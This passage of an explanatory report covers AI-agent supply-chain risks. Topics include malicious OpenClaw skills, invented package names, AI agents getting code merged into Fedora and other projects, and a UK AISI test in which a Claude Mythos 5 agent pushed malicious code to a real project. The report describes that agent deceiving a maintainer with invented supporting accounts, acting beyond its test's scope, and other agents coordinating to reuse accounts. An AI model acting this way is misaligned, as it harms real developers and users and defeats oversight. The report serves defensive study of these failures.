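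The objection is much stronger for code that scanners miss. The XZ and event-stream attacks came to light only because people ran the affected versions. Datadog also expects some attackers to adapt to cooldowns by making their code wait. Somebody therefore has to run new versions early, preferably on machines that hold no valuable credentials and can connect only to approved addresses. Users of Debian's development branches already do some of this testing for its stable releases. Companies that rely on a cooldown could support such testing, or contribute reviews of the packages they use most, so that new versions get some scrutiny during the cooldown.

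## OpenClaw: an AI agent that people install themselves

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that runs on its users' devices and takes instructions through the messaging apps they already use. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025. The language model behind it (Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, for example) usually runs on a company's servers. OpenClaw is a harness, which means it carries out the model's instructions on the user's machine by reading files, running commands and sending messages.

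By 26 August 2026 the project had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, up from 247,000 in early March. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. A star is a bookmark that any account holder can add with one click, so the total doesn't measure installations. Many people who add a star may never run the program, and others run it without adding one.

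People who run OpenClaw tend to give it a lot of access. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists e-mail, WhatsApp, calendars and notes among the things they connect to it. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of OpenClaw's add-ons, also mentions Slack workspaces and financial accounts. Restrictions quickly make the assistant less useful, since it can't arrange a meeting, for example, without reading a calendar. Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to balance convenience against safe defaults, and users complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on what the agent could reach. In January one maintainer warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who did not understand the command line, and in March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies and banks, but the project kept gaining stars on GitHub.

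### Harmful skills on ClawHub

Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, mostly from a marketplace called ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a document of instructions, sometimes with scripts. When a task seems to match a skill's description, the agent loads the document and may follow it. A skill can therefore do harm through its instructions alone.

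In late January 2026 Koi began an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills, and 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign. Koi credits the idea for the audit to an OpenClaw bot belonging to one of its researchers, Oren Yomtov, who checked every finding. Koi wrote its account of the audit in the bot's voice.

The skills offered things people wanted, such as video summaries and cryptocurrency tools, but told users to first install a separate program, which stole passwords and other data. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake requirement like this in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. A skill that requires an unfamiliar download therefore deserves suspicion.

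*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill took only one instruction file and an account more than a week old. The security company Antiy traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Checking publishers' identities, or limiting how much a new account can publish, would have made the campaign harder.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. One of the lowest comes from a study, summarised in *SKILLLITE* (2026), that counted only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers had confirmed.

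| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (12%) | Full audit, checked by a researcher |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | more than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 (about 8%) | Continued scanning |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (2%) | Judged "likely malicious" against a list of known risks |
| Study summarised in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 from public registries | 157 (0.2%) | Confirmed behaviour |
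| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 (0.3%) | ClawHub's automated verdict |

These figures depend on when the skills were counted, because ClawHub removed many harmful ones after February, and on how they were counted. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but it counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under another name, and it did not review everything its scanner had flagged, for lack of time. Koi's 12% mostly reflects how many skills one group uploaded. None of these figures measures how many people installed a harmful skill.

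### Screening since February

The early findings led ClawHub to screen skills and block downloads of those it judged malicious. It uses three kinds of scanner. VirusTotal checks a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines, static analysis searches the text and code for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much authority. A language model review called ClawScan combines their results with information about the skill's origin and gives a verdict.

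Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the scanners on the skills that ClawHub offered on 31 May. The table shows the share of skills that each scanner flagged, grouped by ClawScan's verdict.

| Scanner | 206 malicious skills | 25,504 suspicious skills | 41,743 clean skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 72.8% | 12.7% | 4.4% |
| Static analysis | 12.6% | 12.0% | 3.2% |
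| SkillSpector | 6.8% | 75.3% | 32.7% |
| No scanner | 24.3% | 20.9% | 63.4% |

The scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things, but a marketplace that relied on SkillSpector alone would have missed 192 of the 206 malicious skills. The comparison also can't show how often ClawScan was right, because its verdicts came from a model that had seen the scanners' results, and the published data include no human judgements to compare them with.

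"Suspicious" here means someone should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, a remote control for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer who had not properly disclosed some of the ways it could receive commands. "Malicious" also covers skills that may not harm the person who installs them, such as a browser tool that openly promises to evade websites' bot checks.

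Koc and colleagues recommend layers of different checks, including test runs in a sandbox. They consider sandbox tests the most accurate method, but expensive for a whole marketplace. Signing was still a proposal when they wrote. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that the screening had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw deleted the skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 advises organisations to check a skill's publisher and files, and to investigate any network connection that its documentation doesn't explain.

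### ESET's wider survey

The security company ESET (2026) looked beyond ClawHub. In a report published on 8 July 2026, it said it had analysed almost 900,000 skills from popular repositories and found about 25,000 suspicious ones and more than 3,000 malicious ones. In March, it had scanned only 60,000 skills, of which about 10,000 were suspicious and 600 malicious.

The number of malicious skills grew about fivefold, which Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported as a significant rise. But the number of skills scanned grew fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. The count also covers more than traps for unsuspecting users. It includes skills that help people attack others' networks, and some users of those skills presumably knew what they were getting.

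ESET examined a smaller set of skills more closely and found that 84% ran commands that the user hadn't started. This is often legitimate, because agents are meant to automate tasks. ESET was more concerned about combinations, such as a skill with an unclear purpose that also handles passwords. It also found one skill designed to modify itself. Such a skill could pass a review at installation and later change without any update from its publisher, so reviewers would have to keep checking what it does or prohibit self-modification.

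ESET also warns about skills advertised as security scanners that perform only basic checks, because an agent may present their "safe" result with great confidence. Koi responded to ClawHavoc with a skill called Clawdex, which checks other skills against a list of those Koi has flagged. Koi describes it as a first line of defence. An ESET adviser told Palmer that users can partly protect themselves by refusing tools that request broad access for a simple task. The same advice applies to browser extensions, though an agent can do more with the access.

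### What OpenClaw shows about adoption

Most of the attackers in the earlier cases took over software that already had users. OpenClaw started with none and had 247,000 stars within about 14 weeks. People knew they were installing an AI agent, so it didn't have to deceive them, and many connected it to their private messages because it was useful. This is stronger evidence for the second of the five conditions, adoption, than a hijacked package or a purchased extension.

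The case is also relevant to the fourth condition, the value of access. An assistant may already have its user's e-mail, files and logins, whereas a photo program has to search the computer for anything worth taking. The people behind ClawHavoc evidently thought such users were worth targeting.

But people built OpenClaw, publicised it and decided to install it. The agent did not aim to spread, and humans wrote the harmful skills, mostly for ordinary theft. One success also does not show that an AI could repeat it. OpenClaw had a publicly known creator and open code, while an AI that hid its role would lack the known creator and perhaps the open code.

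The companies that supply the models keep some control as well. If a user runs OpenClaw on Claude, Anthropic can suspend the account, and the assistant stops working until the user chooses another model. An AI trying to persist through such a program would depend on a supplier that could end its access.

### Agents that choose their own dependencies

OpenClaw's users chose to install the assistant, but they may have no say in what an agent installs afterwards. In *SoK*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ordinary software, whose developers list its dependencies and can check them before release. An agent picks up tools and libraries while it works. In their example, a company asks an agent to book a trip to Berlin. The agent finds a blog post about a hotel discount, then downloads and runs a Python library that the post recommends. Nobody at the company could have reviewed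 the library in advance, because nobody knew the agent would use it.

Bloom Security's figures suggest that coding agents do this routinely, so a new package may gain users without any person choosing it. Yang and colleagues argue that whether an agent may run a tool should depend on proof of the tool's origin, not on how well its description fits the task. Companies can also let agents install only approved packages and require a person to approve additions. OpenClaw's maintainers responded to recent supply chain attacks by reducing their core dependencies and getting to know the people who maintain the rest.

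### Package names that do not exist

Language models sometimes make up the names of packages they recommend. Installation normally fails, but if someone has registered the made-up name, the user or agent installs that person's code. Security researchers call deliberately registering such names slopsquatting.

The newest measurements come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), revised in November. Churilov gave five models the same set of nearly 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript, then searched PyPI and npm for the package names in their answers. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

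| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last on the first measure and first on the second because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code can't name a package. A 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues used the same questions and found average rates of 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, does about as well as the commercial models.

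These rates are for models answering from memory. Churilov did not test agents that look up a package before installing it, and looking it up could eliminate many of the errors. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, roughly 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep criminals from using the names. All five models invented the same 104 names. A harmful package under one of these shared names could reach users of several companies' models, so registries would gain most by reserving them first.

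*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) studied the smaller models that people run on their own computers, using a checker that makes the model try again when a package looks suspicious. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the checker still found a problem after the second attempt in 0% to 10% of routine coding tasks and 40% to 73% of tasks written to provoke invented names. These rates aren't comparable with Churilov's, because half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. The checker flagged these because of details such as the number of maintainers or a missing link to a GitHub repository. Some of these packages may be legitimate, but if others are traps, checking only that a name exists would let them through.

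Registries already block some of the names. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of names that all five models had invented, its security team found that 41 could still be registered. npm prevents outsiders from publishing under an organisation's prefix. After removing malware, it often leaves a placeholder so that nobody else can take the name. The models still suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, and 13 of these had an npm placeholder.

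Cooldowns and GitHub's package firewall can hold back newly registered names. A name registered months ago would pass, so agents also need an approved list or a check of who maintains the package, like Raj and Sahu's.

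## AI agents whose code open-source projects accepted

Coding agents also send pull requests to existing open-source projects, and maintainers merge many of them, so people who install the software install code that agents wrote. In the first half of 2026, two contributors that were apparently AI agents got changes merged into well-known projects. There is no public evidence of a backdoor in either case.

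### Kai Gritun

The GitHub account "Kai Gritun" was created on 1 February 2026. By mid-February it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 of those projects had accepted a total of 23 commits (recorded changes to the code) from it. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reported these figures from the security company Socket. Projects that had accepted its changes or were considering them included the build tool Nx and Cloudflare's development kit for programs that run on its network.

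The accepted code seems to have been useful. It passed human review, Socket agreed that it improved the projects, and there is no report of anyone reverting it.

The account's GitHub profile did not say that it was an AI. Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, found out only because the account emailed him. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, mentioned its merged work on OpenClaw, and offered to work on some of PouchDB's open issues. Elsewhere the account advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw. CSO Online does not name an operator. The advertising suggests a commercial motive, since accepted contributions to famous projects are a good reference for someone selling technical help.

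### The change to Fedora's installer

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to the contributor Nathan Giovannini and copied in Fedora's devel mailing list. Williamson said Giovannini's account appeared to be running an AI agent, with erratic results. The agent had assigned itself dozens of bug reports about packages it did not maintain, and had closed others with comments that sometimes just repeated what the reporter had written. It had also persuaded a maintainer of Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora, to merge an incorrect fix.

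*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the Linux news site LWN, explains that the fix was supposed to stop installations from failing, but it preserved a setting for the kernel, the core of the operating system, that seemed unrelated to the bug. Eric Sandeen, another developer on the list, found no basis for the claim that the fix avoided a crash. The code was wrong, but nobody has shown that it was harmful.

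When reviewers objected to the change, the account replied with generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Anaconda 45.5, released on 26 May, included two of the account's pull requests. The Anaconda team had reversed them in its code by 28 May, and AI Beat (2026) dates the corrected release to 2 June.

The account did not present itself as an AI. Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team wrote on Fedora's devel mailing list that it first looked like an eager new contributor, whose replies were a bit odd but always plausible. AI Beat credits the discovery to Yanko Kaneti, who noticed strange changes in Fedora's bug tracker, rather than anything in the agent's code, and mentioned them in a chat channel. This was about seven weeks after the first suspicious activity, on 7 April.

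It is still unclear who ran the agent. The account had a legitimate history going back to at least 2016. Giovannini replied that someone had stolen the login details and that the agent belonged to somebody else. But the reply did not read like Giovannini's earlier messages, Williamson thought, and it named a GitHub account that was only an hour old. Williamson could not tell whether the reply was true, Giovannini had been running the agent all along, or a thief was still answering Giovannini's e-mail.

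Fedora's administrators removed the account's group privileges. Williamson traced related pull requests to other projects, some of which had also accepted changes, and warned their maintainers. Williamson found nothing that looked "outright *malicious*".

Fedora's existing policy on AI contributions makes the human contributor fully accountable and requires openness about the use of AI, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. But if the account was stolen, the person the policy would hold accountable knew nothing about the agent. In *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, a discussion gotmax23 opened, Fedora's steering committee therefore agreed to require a second login factor from "provenpackagers", trusted developers who can change most of Fedora's packages. Of the 114 people in this group, 59 had not set one up, and they had until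 22 September to do so. The rule protects the accounts through which a human or AI intruder could do the most damage, but it would not have prevented this incident, which took place on GitHub and a bug tracker with its own logins.

### What an accepted fix is worth

Socket calls Kai Gritun's activity "reputation farming". A record of accepted changes makes a contributor look trustworthy, and building one used to take so long that it discouraged attackers. "Jia Tan" spent more than two years on XZ before releasing the backdoor. Socket argues that if an agent can build a similar record within weeks, someone could later use that trust for an attack, whatever the agent's current instructions are. Kolman similarly said of Fedora that preparation for an automated attack like the one on XZ might look much like what the Anaconda team had just seen, but did not say that the team had seen such preparation.

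Having a fix accepted doesn't give its author the authority to merge the next change or publish a release. There is no report that Kai Gritun gained such rights anywhere, and its 23 commits were spread across 22 projects, about one in each. Williamson noted that the Fedora account could not resolve the bugs it had assigned itself, because it maintained none of the packages.

This reply is convincing for projects with several active maintainers but weaker for neglected ones such as XZ and event-stream, where a newcomer gained the right to publish. It also leaves out Anaconda, where the agent had no power to publish but the maintainers included its code in a release. An agent without any authority can therefore still get code to users, but each change has to pass review.

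Neither case was necessarily a rehearsal for an attack. In a Hacker News discussion of the LWN article, the commenter jdub thought the Fedora episode was probably just ordinary disrespectful behaviour. The dozens of pointless changes to bug reports fit that explanation at least as well as they fit a patient plan to gain trust.

### How many pull requests come from agents

Agents write a large and growing share of the pull requests on public GitHub. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found visible marks of an agent on 22% of those opened in July. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found them on 32.5% of pull requests in a different sample, which ran to 27 September. Its estimate of Claude Code's pull requests alone rose from 514,000 a week in mid-August to about 1.6 million in late October. These are minimum figures, because agents often work under a developer's name and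 leave no mark.

Maintainers merge most pull requests from AI coding agents. Amplifying gives merge rates of 92% for Claude Code and 87.5% for OpenAI's Codex. But many developers are merging work they asked their own agent to do, so these rates are weak evidence of how a stranger's agent would fare. The agent Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests had led to 23 commits, though some of the requests were still under review.

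In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access rights. Maintainers merged 78.9% of those from humans and 87.4% of those from "silent" agents, which work under a developer's or bot's account but leave traces in the commits. However, when the researchers allowed for differences between projects by comparing pull requests within the same repository, those from silent agents were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than those from humans.

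An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one repository merges 95% of pull requests from humans and 91% of those from agents, while a stricter one merges 60% and 56%. If humans split their pull requests evenly between the two and agents send 90% of theirs to the first, agents have the higher overall merge rate, 87.5% against 77.5%, even though their rate is lower in each repository.

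Agents that identified themselves did even worse. Their pull requests were 8.4 percentage points less likely to succeed than human ones for the same type of change in the same repository, while undisclosed agents did about as well as humans on most types. The gap may reflect familiarity rather than a penalty for disclosure, since a developer who uses an agent without saying so may already be known to the project. Still, it gives contributors little reason to disclose that they used an agent.

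Whether a project merges an agent's code is also weak evidence of the code's quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that acceptance was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent.

### Maintainer review under pressure

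When a pull request arrives, automated tests usually run first. A maintainer then reads the changed lines and considers whether they work as described, whether they break anything else, and whether the maintainers are willing to look after them for years. Review is the main chance to stop a bad change before it becomes part of a program.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, mostly from 2025, had no recorded human review. Other agents had reviewed about a quarter of that group. The paper notes that maintainers may look at code without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests with no review at all fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. Automated reviewers may account for some of the drop.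 In July and August, Amplifying checked 268 merged agent pull requests, excluding small personal projects, and found that a human other than the author had reviewed 45.5% of them. Projects can close this gap by requiring human approval before every merge.

The volume of AI-written submissions makes careful review harder. Barrak and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were about four times as large as humans'. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026) reported that maintainers also have to deal with AI-written reports of security flaws, many of them vague or wrong.

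Agents' persistence is a separate problem, because an agent can produce another plausible answer in seconds and a person then has to spend time checking it. The Anaconda reviewers did notice that something was wrong, but Kolman said the team had spent quite a lot of time on these pull requests. In the UK test in July, an AI argued for a change that really was malicious. Some agents do more than argue. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how an agent publicly attacked a maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment.

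A maintainer can end such an argument by closing the pull request. Another Hacker News commenter, bawolff, was shocked that the Anaconda maintainer had given in, because in the projects bawolff knows, contributors who overwhelm a maintainer get banned. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Nicholas Tindle, who maintains the AI agent project AutoGPT, gives another reason to refuse, which is that whoever merges the code has to maintain it forever. A second reviewer would also help, since someone who hasn't spent days in the discussion may find it easier to say no.

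Reviewers usually see one pull request at a time and may not know what the same account is doing elsewhere. AI Beat recommends tools that look across projects and flag accounts that have short histories and touch security-relevant code. Such a tool might have flagged Kai Gritun. The Fedora account would have been harder to catch this way because it had a ten-year history, and a sudden change in its behaviour was the better clue.

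### New rules in 2026

Most written rules about AI contributions are less than a year old. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of 92 separate policy files tracked in the study, 84 dated from 2026.

| What the policy says | Share of 281 policies |
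|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

An earlier study of 118 projects, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), found that 78% allowed AI. Projects are less accepting of fully autonomous agents, but Hora and colleagues counted only about 26 rules against them.

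Disclosure rules depend on contributors telling the truth, but breaking them still gives maintainers a reason to remove an account without first proving that its code is bad. The rules also conflict, since some projects require a label in the commit message to credit the AI, while others forbid the label that some agents add by default. A common format would make honest disclosure easier and let software check for it.

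Other rules limit what newcomers can do. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* lists new controls that let a project cap the number of pull requests that someone without write access may have open at once, accept pull requests only from collaborators, or switch them off. The cap stops one account from flooding a project, but it would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, who opened about one pull request per repository. A limit on a new account's pull requests across all of GitHub would address that pattern.

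AutoGPT tries to make sure that a person is involved in each contribution by requiring the contributor to sign a legal agreement in a web browser while logged in to GitHub. The project closes the pull request if nobody signs within a week. Tindle says this step brings in a human because agents are bad at it today, though it may stop working as they get better at using browsers. AutoGPT also requires tests that cover 80% of its server code. Tindle reports that the project now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, and that the usual problem is working code that doesn't fit its plans. The database project SQLite is much stricter and accepts bug reports but no code from outsiders.

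## The 2026 UK test in which an AI submitted malicious code to a real project

In July 2026 an AI agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented people to support it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the agent at the time. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or to target that project. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Unlike in the Kai Gritun and Fedora cases, the code was certainly malicious, and investigators have the agent's instructions and written reasoning.

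### A simulated network and a real internet connection

To measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, AISI asks them to break into a simulated network called a cyber range and usually to retrieve a protected piece of data from it. This exercise compared a new range with an existing one, in 122 runs by seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the models open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. The testers had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Both choices were common in such tests because they let testers measure the most a model can do.

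In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that this agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, mainly for defensive security work.

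In some runs, the testers mistakenly gave agents on the more difficult range the instructions for the easier one, which made the task harder by forbidding the intended way in. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of the 10 runs with this mistake. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. But the mistake does not fully explain what happened, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

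### The pull request to myNetwork

The agent in the most serious run was given the faulty instructions. After trying permitted methods and failing, it noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub. It wrongly concluded that it could reach the machine through a project called myNetwork, which belonged to a developer who had nothing to do with the test.

The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name, submitted its change and emailed the maintainer while posing as a human user. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on an interview Demir gave to Reuters, the agent then altered the pull request to make it look harmless and kept asking the maintainer to merge it.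 A second invented account then joined the discussion, claimed to have reviewed the change and called it helpful.

Demir did not know that an AI controlled both accounts, and began to doubt the original warning. To check, Demir ran the code in a sandbox, analysed it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer reached the same conclusion and closed the pull request.

Cox suspects that invented supporters had also pressured the founder of XZ. Fedora's installer team had given in to an agent that kept arguing. Demir's doubts suggest that even a reviewer who is right can waver when two accounts agree with each other. Running the code in isolation gave an answer that didn't depend on who argued best. Maintainers can likewise give no weight to endorsements from accounts they don't know, and ask for an independent test before they merge anything a reviewer has called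 malicious.

AISI does not find the result reassuring. It says that in several cases the margin was narrow, and that whether the attack succeeded depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. A project with one tired maintainer and no passing student would have had less protection. The remedies from the previous cases, such as requiring a second reviewer and limiting what new accounts can submit, would give such a project some of the protection that myNetwork got by luck.

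### How AISI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had found the pull request, stopped every run and isolated the machines. The attempt on myNetwork apparently ended for a different reason. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that this run stopped because the agent used up its text allowance while still pressing the maintainers.

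The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, about three days before the alert. AISI caught it through general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked. The institute is now adding monitors that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and its testers must justify each request for internet access. It has also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews.

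The review of the other runs also found that an agent had left public messages on GitHub, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. As with the message board in the Hugging Face incident, the agents influenced each other through text, without any copying of model weights. GitHub suspended one account that an agent had used for malicious repositories, and after the incident AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Without this kind of cleanup, stopping one agent may leave accounts that the next can use.

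### A means of finishing the task

AISI concludes that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. It did not try to copy itself or gain lasting access to computers. The agent had no instructions about deceiving people, and it chose on its own to disguise its malicious code as a helpful contribution to a project. AISI had not told it to avoid deception because it thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend.

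An AI therefore doesn't need a goal of spreading to try to place its code on strangers' machines. It may be enough that access would help with some other job. This weakens one doubt about the self-replication experiments, which is that researchers had to ask for the behaviour or set up a trigger for it. In this test, the pressure came from a hard task and a faulty prompt.

The test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the agent was assigned a cyberattack and the usual safeguards were off. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic found that the safety classifiers on Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the finding doesn't cover organisations that use Mythos 5, which comes without those classifiers. These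 organisations can reduce the risk by limiting which internet addresses an agent can reach and monitoring what it does there.

Mythos 5 had got further in another test. According to Anthropic's September assessment of its own incidents, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during an exercise built by an outside company. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

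An upload to PyPI, unlike a pull request, needs no approval. This may be why the upload reached other people's machines and the pull request did not, though two cases aren't enough to establish it. Scanning before publication, which npm has introduced for staged releases, would add a check that PyPI lacked.

Anthropic rated the two incidents as about equally serious. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October as AISI's follow-up, it considered the UK case somewhat milder in one respect, because the agent had tried permitted methods first and had little chance of succeeding with them. It considered the dishonesty worse, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had never before seen one of its models try to manipulate real people in this way.

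### Whether the model recognised real people

During the incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning often described the people it was targeting as "personas", characters invented for the exercise. Cyber ranges do contain simulated people and services, so one explanation is that the model mistook the maintainer for a simulated person and saw nothing wrong with attacking. If so, clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

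AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the incident without internet access, while another AI model supplied the responses that the agent would have received. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe the method. An agent on a long task produces more text than its model can take in at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its pull request and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. From each version they did two things:

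1. They let the model carry on with its task and recorded whether it continued the attack.
2. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but it continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. "Continuing" includes preparing a further attack as well as carrying one out, so these figures don't mean that every run ended with malicious code.

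An honest mistake can't explain this, at least in the replays, because Mythos 5 could identify a real target when asked but kept attacking in the same situation when nobody asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than in answers to direct questions, but they don't have enough information about the training to check.

Anthropic's replays give a more hopeful result for the start of the attack. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from early points in the record, the model began the attack in 83% of replays. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into what the model had already written. When restarted from the middle or end of the attack, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic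 suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up as the attack proceeds.

Timing may explain why these results differ. AISI's replay began when the agent had already chosen its target and was about to submit the change, and clarifications had little effect from there. Anthropic's most effective edit came earlier, but it also altered the model's own reasoning instead of adding facts to a summary, so timing may not be the whole explanation. It is safer for a supervisor to review an agent's plan before it contacts outsiders, and to end the run once an attack has begun, because a correction may not be enough.

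### The reasons the model gave

Mythos 5 gave reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds that they judged clearly invalid. Most commonly, the model took a file in the project with instructions for Claude as a sign that the project was a planted target. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. Mythos 5 also treated the year 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. A third, circular argument was that the exercise had to have a solution, so the only route the agent had found must be the intended one.

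Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task. They suspect that rewarding models for finishing tasks during training may encourage this, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

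Anthropic came to a similar view of the PyPI incident. In July it took its model's statements at face value and said that Claude seemed to attack real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September it had decided that the model's reasoning was biased. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the training.

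Neither investigation establishes what the model "knew", because both rely on its written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not match the process that produced its actions. In AISI's replays, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

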